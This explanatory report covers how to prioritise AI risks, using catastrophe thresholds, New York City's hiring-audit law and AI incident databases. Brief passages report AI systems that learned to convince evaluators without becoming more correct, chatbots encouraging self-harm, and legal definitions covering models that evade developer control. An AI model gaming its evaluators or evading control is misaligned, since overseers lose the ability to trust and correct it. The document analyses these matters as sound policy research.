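# Prioritising AI risks when some can be measured now and others are slow or hard to measure

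## Measurable harms, slow harms and catastrophic harms

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm in many ways, and no government, company or charitable funder can work on all of them at once. AI risk prioritisation means deciding which get money, staff and legal attention first. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, using a classification that condenses 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks. The risks range from discrimination and fraud to weapons development, unemployment and AI systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. A harm is damage that has already occurred to people, property, rights or institutions. A risk is a harm that might occur, described by its likelihood and severity.

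A regulator might have to divide its budget for the coming year between two problems. The first is a set of complaints from job applicants who say that screening software rejected them because of their race or age. The second is a warning from scientists that an AI system could help someone make and release an engineered virus. The complaints include dates, employers and names, while the scientists have laboratory tests and arguments but no past event to point to.

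The textbook answer is to compare expected harm, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, for roughly this advice, which is to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then share out effort in proportion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineered pandemic would kill one million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths, and the pandemic probably goes to the top of the list. If the chance is 1 in 1,000,000, the expected harm is one death. The ranking depends on which figure is nearer the truth, and the regulator has no record of past events from which to judge that.

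### Measurability, lag and severity

Harms differ in how easily they can be measured, in how severe they are, and in their lag, meaning the time between the cause of a harm and the moment anyone can observe it. Actual cases do not fit on a single scale running from measurable, quick and small to catastrophic and remote, though people who contrast "present harms" with "future risks" tend to treat them as if they did.

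Bias in hiring software can be measured within months of installation. An auditor with access to the records can compare the share of men and women, or of different ethnic groups, whom the tool passes on to an interview. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists algorithmic bias in hiring among individual and local risks, along with self-driving car crashes and leaks of personal data. Each rejection hurts one person, but the same product may screen a great many applicants.

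Job losses are also measurable, because statistical agencies count employment regularly, but they develop slowly. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, and economists then have to separate its effect from other influences such as interest rates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the scientific evidence, with contributions from more than 100 experts. In research published before December 2025, it found no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. These findings are consistent with either a small effect or the beginning of a large one.

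An AI-assisted pandemic might be sudden, and its harm would be measurable once it came, because epidemiologists would start counting the dead within weeks. But nobody can measure the risk beforehand, because there are no past cases from which to work out a frequency. The lag also depends on where it is measured from. It is short if measured from when someone releases the virus, but possibly years if measured from when a company releases the AI model that helped.

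Saeri and colleagues use "concentration of power" to mean the gathering of power and resources by those who own or have access to powerful AI systems. This happens slowly and has no agreed metric. An analyst could reach different conclusions by tracking market shares, ownership of computing hardware or political donations. Saeri and colleagues list it among the risks for which estimates are especially hard to calibrate because historical base rates (frequencies of past cases) are lacking.

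People who broadly agree about how severe a harm would be can still disagree about how soon it could arrive. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that its contributing experts disagreed about the timing of the worst outcomes, such as large-scale unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of human control over AI. Some thought these were decades away, while others thought severe dangers to public safety could arrive within a few years.

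Companies have less reason to pay for safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Regulators likewise face more pressure over harms that have already happened than over possible future ones, because existing victims, such as rejected applicants, can go to court or write to a newspaper.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Even a plain count of incidents, meaning recorded events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, needs a second number beside it. Forty complaints about a hiring tool mean one thing if it screened 400 people and another if it screened four million. The number screened is the exposure: the people, uses or decisions in which the harm could have occurred. Dividing harms by exposure gives a rate, and without rates a popular product will nearly always look worse than an obscure one. (Labour economists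 use "AI exposure" in another sense, for how far AI could do the tasks that make up an occupation.)

When researchers cannot measure a harm directly, they measure a proxy for it instead. Weapons research is the starkest case, because a scientist who tested whether a chatbot helps novices make a pathogen could break national security law or an arms treaty. Researchers therefore often use what Bengio and colleagues call "benign proxy tasks", such as culturing low-risk bacteria or synthesising pharmaceuticals. They compare people who have AI help with people who have, for example, only the internet, and call the difference in success the uplift.

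A leading indicator is a proxy that should change before the harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues cite a British study in which new hiring slowed significantly, especially for junior posts, at firms highly exposed to AI after ChatGPT came out. That slowdown could be a leading indicator of unemployment among young workers, or a false alarm if the firms had some other reason to cut back, and the two look the same when the slowdown appears.

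A proxy's usefulness depends on its validity, or how closely it tracks what its users want to know. AI tests often have low validity. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models (the systems behind chatbots) to sound warm or empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models, so a buyer who looked only at the scores would have missed the problem. Part of the difficulty is that many tests measure capability (what a system can do), while harm also depends on propensity (what it tends to do when it has the chance).

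A valid proxy tends to become less valid when it is used as a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A proxy only partly matches the thing it stands for, and effort to raise the proxy goes to whatever raises it most easily, which may well not improve the thing itself. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers wanted AI systems to give correct answers and used feedback from human evaluators as the target. The systems' answers became more convincing to the evaluators but were not correct more often. The evaluators' approval was presumably some guide to correctness before the training, and it was a worse guide afterwards.

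### Where "catastrophic" begins

A catastrophic risk is a risk of deaths or losses above some very high threshold. The thresholds in use differ widely.

Saeri and colleagues gave their experts a five-level severity scale covering ten areas of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", starts at more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in financial loss. It also includes harms that can't be measured in deaths or dollars, such as global democratic collapse, "authoritarian lock-in" and global systemic oppression.

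California's legislature chose a much lower bar in SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most powerful AI models. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Two further conditions narrow this a good deal. The damage must arise from a single incident. And in that incident the model must be doing at least one of the following:

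- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form, and from lawful activity of the federal government. Legislators could have chosen a number other than 50. An earlier version of the bill, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people.

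Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly 10% of the world's population, now about 800 million people, across a wide area, and humanity could still recover. If humanity could not recover, they call the risk existential. The people affected need not be killed. One of their historical examples is the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people, well under a tenth of the world's population at the time.

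The events in the table below are invented, and assume an AI model powerful enough for the California law to apply.

| Event | SB 53 | Saeri and colleagues | Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system acting without supervision attacks a hospital network and 60 patients die | Catastrophic | "Substantial", the middle level of five | Local |
| A novice with expert-level AI help releases a virus that kills two million | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Catastrophic only if some 800 million people are affected |
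| Automation costs 900 million people their jobs over five years | Outside the definition | Catastrophic if losses pass $100 billion | Catastrophic |
| Rulers use AI to fix authoritarian government in place worldwide | Outside the definition | Catastrophic | Existential if nobody can ever remove them |
| Hiring software wrongly rejects 200,000 applicants | Outside the definition | Below catastrophic | Local |

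One million deaths is 20,000 times as many as 50, but the conditions attached to a number can matter more than the number itself. SB 53 requires a single incident and a listed kind of conduct, so gradual job loss and concentration of power cannot qualify, however large they are. This restriction is defensible in a law largely about publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, since an incident report needs an event with a date. It becomes a problem if readers treat the law's definition as a full list of what could go badly wrong.

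The financial threshold for a "catastrophe" can be close to harms that are already measured. Saeri and colleagues first set theirs at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because estimates already put the yearly damage from some of the risks above $10 billion. With the lower threshold, their experts would have been forecasting something that was arguably happening every year. The change left a gap in the scale, since "severe" stops at $10 billion and a loss of $50 billion fits no level. They also concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent across areas of harm, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

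Probability estimates depend on how catastrophe is defined. The experts on the Delphi panel, who were surveyed in rounds and shown one another's reasoning, put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030. The definitions can't explain the whole gap, because the people and the questions also differed. Still, a "probability of AI catastrophe" quoted without its definition leaves out a large part of the claim.

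### The evidence dilemma

The regulator might prefer to wait for better data, because thresholds are disputed and some probabilities are close to guesswork. This leads to what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because AI systems change within months, while evidence about their effects on society takes much longer to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

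SB 53 may illustrate a drawback of acting early. According to the text in AGORA, the law applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold made sense when more training was the main way to make a model more powerful. Developers can now also improve results by spending more computing power each time someone uses a model, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may weaken rules based on training alone. The legislature foresaw some need for updates. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers, though its recommendations need not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

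Bengio and colleagues regard the evidence as firm for some risks. Criminals use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers also use it in cyber operations. In one competition, an AI agent, a system that acts with little human supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Unreliable AI output has already led to medical misdiagnoses and to court filings that cite invented precedents. Even for documented harms such as the scams and intimate images, however, systematic data on how common and how serious they are remains limited.

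They treat biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, the labour market and human autonomy as much less certain. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Expert views on it range from finding human extinction plausible to dismissing such outcomes. The judgement that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities applies to the systems of 2025. Early results on autonomy include a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% after some months of working with it. The regulator's complaints file appears under neither heading because this edition left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. That choice of scope does not imply any judgement about how much discrimination matters.

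Waiting for more evidence helps more with some harms than with others. Another year of complaints about hiring software gives the regulator a better estimate of the bias, but applicants are unfairly rejected in the meantime. Another year of employment data also helps, but many of the workers will have lost their jobs by the time the trend is clear. A year without an engineered pandemic is very weak evidence about whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, because such a year is likely in either case. And if power does become concentrated, people who wait for proof may no longer be able to act on it.

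People also disagree about how much proof a government or company should require before it acts, which is called its evidentiary standard. Some AI developers have already had to choose a standard. In 2025 several of them tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic, one of these developers, had no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold at which it had promised stronger safeguards, but it applied those safeguards anyway when it released the model.

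## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Bias in hiring software ought to be one of the easier AI harms to measure, because employers already hold the records and the calculation is no harder than division. In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires employers to have this calculation done and publish the results. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law's record since then gives some idea of how much measurement happens when a harm is easy to measure.

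### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Spam filters and spreadsheets are exempt. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed its scope in the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Software "substantially assists" an employer only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. An employer that gives the software's score and a recruiter's rating equal weight therefore seems to fall outside the law, though another employer using the same software could be covered.

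The employer or employment agency must make sure that an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The vendor that built the software has no such duty, though it may arrange an audit for its customers, according to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The employer must then publish a summary on its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category of sex and race, and the results for each. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess. Applicants can ask for a different process, but the law doesn't require the employer to provide one.

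The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day.

### The impact ratio

When a tool chooses which applicants move forward, the audit must report each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. For example, if a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 30 of 100 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75.

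Some tools score applicants instead of choosing them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, this comparison can miss a large disparity, because two groups can have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top 5%.

American regulators have long compared hiring rates in this way. Under the federal "four-fifths" guideline, a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact and calls for a closer look. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages one group, whatever the employer intended. The guideline is a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't settle a court case. Local Law 144 uses the same formula but doesn't set 0.8 as a pass mark. According to the department's answers, the law doesn't require anyone to act on an audit's findings. An employer could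 publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might well be violating other laws.

A ratio also means little without the number of people behind it. All three rows below have a ratio of 0.75.

| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Ratio with one more woman selected | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 80 of 200 | 30 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 1.69 |
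| 800 of 2,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.7525 | 5.36 |

In the first row, a single decision separates an apparent failure from perfect equality. The last column shows how large the gap is compared with what luck would produce. If s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p the share of all applicants selected, then

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

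*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applies this test with the usual cut-off of 1.96. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap large enough to reach the cut-off about 5% of the time. Even the example with 300 applicants falls short of it, so its ratio of 0.75 could be due to chance.

The department has not set a test of statistical significance. An example table in its final rule, for an imaginary tool that scores "culture fit", includes a group of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women. Two of them score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.67. If a third had scored above it, the ratio would have been 1.0.

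Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but a group's share is a poor guide to how reliable its ratio is. The four women are 4 of 168 applicants, just over 2%, so their ratio stays in. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people even though its ratio would be quite stable. In the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, 20% of the ratios were left out under the 2% rule, most of them for indigenous groups.

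### Who published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching for audits in October and November 2023, much as a job applicant might. Of the 391 employers in the sample, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

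The researchers could not tell how many of the roughly 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use hiring software, may have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition, or may have commissioned an audit and not published it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers called this situation "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether an audit is missing or was never required. The sample also leaned towards firms that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or shops.

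Nearly all the published results were favourable, with nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. (The study puts the share above the threshold at 96%, but its own count works out at about 98%.) However, *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study based on interviews with 16 audit experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. *Null Compliance* reports that some interviewees thought many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

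An employer's lawyer might reasonably advise withholding a bad audit result, because the city's fines are modest and a published ratio of 0.7 is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue. If employers do withhold bad results, the 0.8 guideline affects which audits the public sees without necessarily making any software fairer, which is a version of Goodhart's law.

### Who checked

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective"; the law firm DLA Piper summarises the findings in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department enforcing the law relied mainly on complaints and received very few.

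One reason may have been the telephone system. When state auditors made test calls about hiring software to 311, the city's public helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller came away with instructions to complain to the very employer accused of breaking the law. (Their firm sells bias audits, so it has some interest in stricter enforcement.)

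The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, including problems with the quality of the audit and the independence of the auditor. Cornell researchers or the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified all 32 companies as having published an audit, so checking them could reveal a bad audit but not an employer that had published none.

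In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints and better reviews of audits. It declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Its refusal to do the research is hard to defend, because it was treating the lack of complaints as reassuring after auditors had shown that most of their own calls were misdirected.

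### How averages hide bias

An audit done honestly and on time can still miss bias, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. The department says the employers don't have to be filling the same type of job. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for another. In each job, the disadvantaged group's selection rate is 0.6 times the other group's. In the pooled data, the tool selects 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1.0.

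Something like this happened on a large scale at pymetrics, a company whose software judges applicants by how they play online games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from late 2018 to the end of 2022. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Federal guidelines, however, call for assessing discrimination job by job. Testing each position separately, the researchers found adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap, in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. They adjusted that figure for the false positives expected from so many tests. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact.

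The company got these results even though it had tried to remove bias from each model it built. The results cover one vendor and predate enforcement of the New York law. About 60% of the applicants did not give their race. Missing data is also a problem for the city's audits, because the department forbids auditors to infer race or sex from other data. Still, the pooled figures alone would have looked reassuring.

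*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found a similar contrast between an overall figure and its parts. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. But the ratio was 0.786 for shortlisting to mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs, and men's and women's salaries differed within 15 of 20 sectors. A New York audit limited to who got hired would not have shown these disparities.

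For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick and colleagues collected every New York audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all. They call the audits "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias", although employers and vendors had suggested otherwise.

### What the ratio leaves out

The required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. Age would be easy to add. It is also the subject of the best-known American lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man who had applied for more than 150 jobs through Workday's website claims that its AI discriminated against older applicants. In May 2025 the court conditionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, according to the National Law Review's *AI Employment Law*. Disability would be harder to add because many applicants do not disclose one, and a single ratio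 for all disabled applicants could hide differences between disabilities. For example, a timed game that screens out someone with a tremor may be no trouble for someone who is deaf.

The ratio leaves out people who never apply. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio is 1.0, even if very few women saw the advertisement or many chose not to apply because they would face an automated test. The law does not cover software that searches for candidates or invites them to apply, so an employer can use a biased tool at that stage without an audit.

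The ratio also doesn't measure whether a test is related to the job. A lottery would score close to 1.0 but be useless for choosing a surgeon, and a demanding test of surgical skill might be justified even if it scored 0.7. Under federal law, an employer whose tool has a disparate impact must show that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity. New York's audits provide evidence about disparate impact but not about this defence.

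Small disadvantages can accumulate over a career. If women advance at 0.9 times the rate of men at each of five successive stages, every stage passes the four-fifths guideline, but women get through all five at only 0.59 times the rate of men. Applicants may also encounter similar software repeatedly. Of the pymetrics applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that applicants would need to send 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. An annual audit of one tool doesn't show these effects because it counts applications and does not follow people.

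### What the audits are good for

A published ratio can be wrong, but other people can check it. Without published audits to re-examine, the Comptroller's staff could not have shown that the city's review was poor. The ratios also have legal uses. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to recognise disparate impact expressly (National Law Review, *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*). This matters more now that President Trump has told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Annual audits should also, in time, produce a record of whether a tool is getting better or worse.

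Past audits are hard to collect because the city keeps no central archive and employers have to display only their latest audit. This is one reason why *Null Compliance* concluded that nobody could tell whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or just making it harder to monitor. Later reviews by Gerchick and colleagues and by the Comptroller examined the audits and their enforcement, which cannot by themselves show a change in who gets hired. To detect such a change, researchers would need selection rates from the same employers before the law, or from similar employers elsewhere. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in the city. Whether its applicants are better off depends on how biased its human recruiters are, which the law does not require employers to audit.

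Hiring bias can be measured in principle, but in New York City it mostly hasn't been, for reasons that have little to do with statistics. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the city's audit law applies to them, they have a motive to hide bad results, and the city has seldom checked. A regulator who set priorities by counting complaints would have ranked hiring software near the bottom, with no way of knowing whether it belonged there. *Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, however an employer claims to use it, and that employers file their audits in one public place. Both changes would probably cost little, and they would at least show how many audits are missing.

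## Counting AI incidents

New York's regulator waited for complaints about hiring software and received very few. People who want to count AI harms of every kind have a similar problem. Most of the world doesn't require anyone to report AI failures, so they mostly count news stories.

### Three databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) was inspired by aviation, where shared accident records have helped make flying safer. It covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors check it and group articles about the same event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors seem to send in stories they come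 across by chance. By May 2024, seven submitters had supplied about 70% of the incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025). The number of recorded incidents therefore depends partly on how much news a few people have time to read.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It includes disputes, such as the one over Adobe's use of competitors' images to train an image generator, as well as harms. Nearly half of its cases in May 2024 were American.

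The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the largest collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor draws on news articles and takes no submissions. Software groups the articles into clusters, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated news. The software links articles only if they appear within four days of each other, so a follow-up story a week later may enter the monitor as a second event.

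In May 2024, AIAAIC held 905 cases and the AIID held 657 incidents. The AIID had grown to 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries from May to July 2026, compared with 108 in Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026. The OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026. The combined figure was about 17,629 in an OECD listing from mid-September and about 18,935 in one from around 10 November.

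Much of the difference between the databases comes from their methods. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three, removed duplicates and discarded OECD reports in which no AI harm had occurred. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, with 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from the OECD monitor.

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AIID incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed 2024's by October. But the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Editors also keep adding old cases, which changes the totals for past years (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*). The rise in recorded incidents could reflect more harm, more journalism about AI or more work by editors.

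### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to reach a public database. Suppose a bank in a country with few English speakers uses a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes.

1. Detection: someone has to notice the harm. Each borrower sees one refusal, and the pattern is visible only in the bank's own data.
2. Attribution: someone has to recognise it as an AI failure. The refusal letter may not mention a model.
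3. Recording: a record has to exist and survive. If the bank replaces the model and deletes the old scores, the evidence is gone.
4. Disclosure: the record has to reach someone who will report it. The bank has no reason to publish it, and no single borrower can afford to sue.
5. Capture: the database has to pick up the report. A story in a local newspaper may never reach a contributor who reads the news in English.
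6. Scope: the report has to fit the database's definition. A pattern that builds up over years may not count as an incident.

When a chatbot tells an American student to die, the incident can pass all six filters in a few days, because the student takes a screenshot, the screenshot spreads and the company apologises. The test calls in New York that never reached the regulator failed at the fourth filter.

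The losses at each filter compound. As an invented example, if each of six filters lets through 90% of cases of one kind of harm, about 53% reach the database. If each lets through 50% of cases of another kind, fewer than 2% do. Two equally common harms would then differ more than thirtyfold in the count, and a regulator who ranked them by incidents would be measuring how easily each passes the filters.

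Incident databases are most likely to miss slow harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) points out that the AIID and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition adds that it must be "sudden". The gradual loss of critical thinking, or of a market for human artists, is not a single event. Li and colleagues also expect the databases to miss things that people hide, such as unauthorised use of AI at work, and to over-represent deepfake impersonations, because these make good news stories.

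### Children and shareholders

Incidents involving children show roughly which harms get recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen et al., 2026) classified 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed or plausibly could have harmed someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. The coders assigned each incident one main harm to the child. The largest categories were harm to dignity and identity (475 incidents, of which 316 involved sexualisation) and psychological harm (409, of which 79 involved addiction or compulsive use).

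In one case, pupils at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates, and the images spread through the school. Both the victims and the makers could be identified. A child who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot companion leaves no comparable evidence, since every message may be harmless by itself. Jiao and colleagues therefore warn against reading their ranking as evidence that sexualisation outweighs dependency. Their coders recorded no cases of desensitisation, presumably because newspapers seldom report it and each incident could be coded for only one harm. The study can't show how many slow harms are missing, because it includes only cases that somebody reported.

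Company disclosures could in principle fill some of the gaps. Firms registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents for which they had a company's filings from both before and after the event. In half of the cases, the company had not mentioned that type of risk either before or after. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

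Companies' disclosures depended heavily on who bore the harm. Their filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to social systems, such as damage to news media, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Alphabet's filings, for example, covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. They did not cover harm to news media, although changes to Google's search algorithms had cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

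This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers randomly reassigned risk types among each company's incidents within each year, 29% of social harms appeared to have been disclosed beforehand, compared with 1% in the actual data. The share of all incidents that companies' disclosures never covered fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social harms it has stayed above 95%. The study excludes privately held companies such as OpenAI, and its matching is lenient, because even a vague sentence about a type of risk counts as disclosure.

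Securities filings exist to protect investors, so they mostly omit harms to everyone else. A funder interested in the concentration of power therefore can't use these filings to fill gaps in the news databases. Direct appeals to companies haven't worked well either. Since 2023 the AIID's editors have collected public responses from the developers and users of the systems involved, but *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports responses for only 5.8% of new incidents.

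### Reporting, exposure and harm per use

Even for harms that do reach the databases, a count mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms reported

Suppose people use an AI system 10 million times in a year, one use in 10,000 causes harm, and 5% of those harms are reported to a database, which gains 50 incidents. The next year, people use the system 30 million times, one use in 20,000 causes harm, and 8% of the harms are reported, so the database gains 120 incidents. The annual count has more than doubled, while actual harm has risen by half and the rate of harm per use has halved. Someone who had only the two counts could not work out how total harm or the rate of harm had changed.

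In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to adjust incident counts for exposure across the most advanced AI systems as a group. They built an incident index from AIID entries, lawsuits and the actions OpenAI and Anthropic report taking against abusive content and accounts. Their usage index combined user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index grew by about 100% a year and the usage index by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by over 80%.

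The fall survives most changes to the ingredients. After the researchers removed any one series, the ratio still ended at between 11% and 31% of its starting value. It is much less clear that the fall measures safety. The index has three annual data points, and a banned account may be a harm prevented. The researchers also suspect that the press covers a shrinking share of AI mishaps as they become routine, which would lower the ratio even if nothing had become safer. The one comparison they could make within a single company, between OpenAI's moderation actions and its message volume, showed a fall of only about 12% from 2024 to 2025. (The lead author works for a company that insures AI systems, and insurers need a way to price this risk.)

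### Chatbots and self-harm

A narrower question is easier to check. Mengesha and colleagues ask analysts to specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as the harm and over what period. In their main example, the exposure is a conversation in which an American user seeks support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. The conversation counts as a harm if the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

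No source counts these conversations directly. The researchers started with ChatGPT's worldwide weekly users, took the American share and scaled it up to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million American weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI has said that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. To estimate the harm, the researchers used OpenAI's tests of its own models. They estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

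| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | about 4 million | about 12 million | 3.0 |
| Harmful conversations | about 2.4 million | about 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The chance that such a conversation went badly fell by almost half, but the number of bad conversations rose by about 1.6 million. Mengesha and colleagues call a pattern "mitigating" when exposure grows while harm per exposure falls, and "escalating" when both grow. "Mitigating" could easily mislead a minister, because here it describes a year in which total harm rose by two-thirds.

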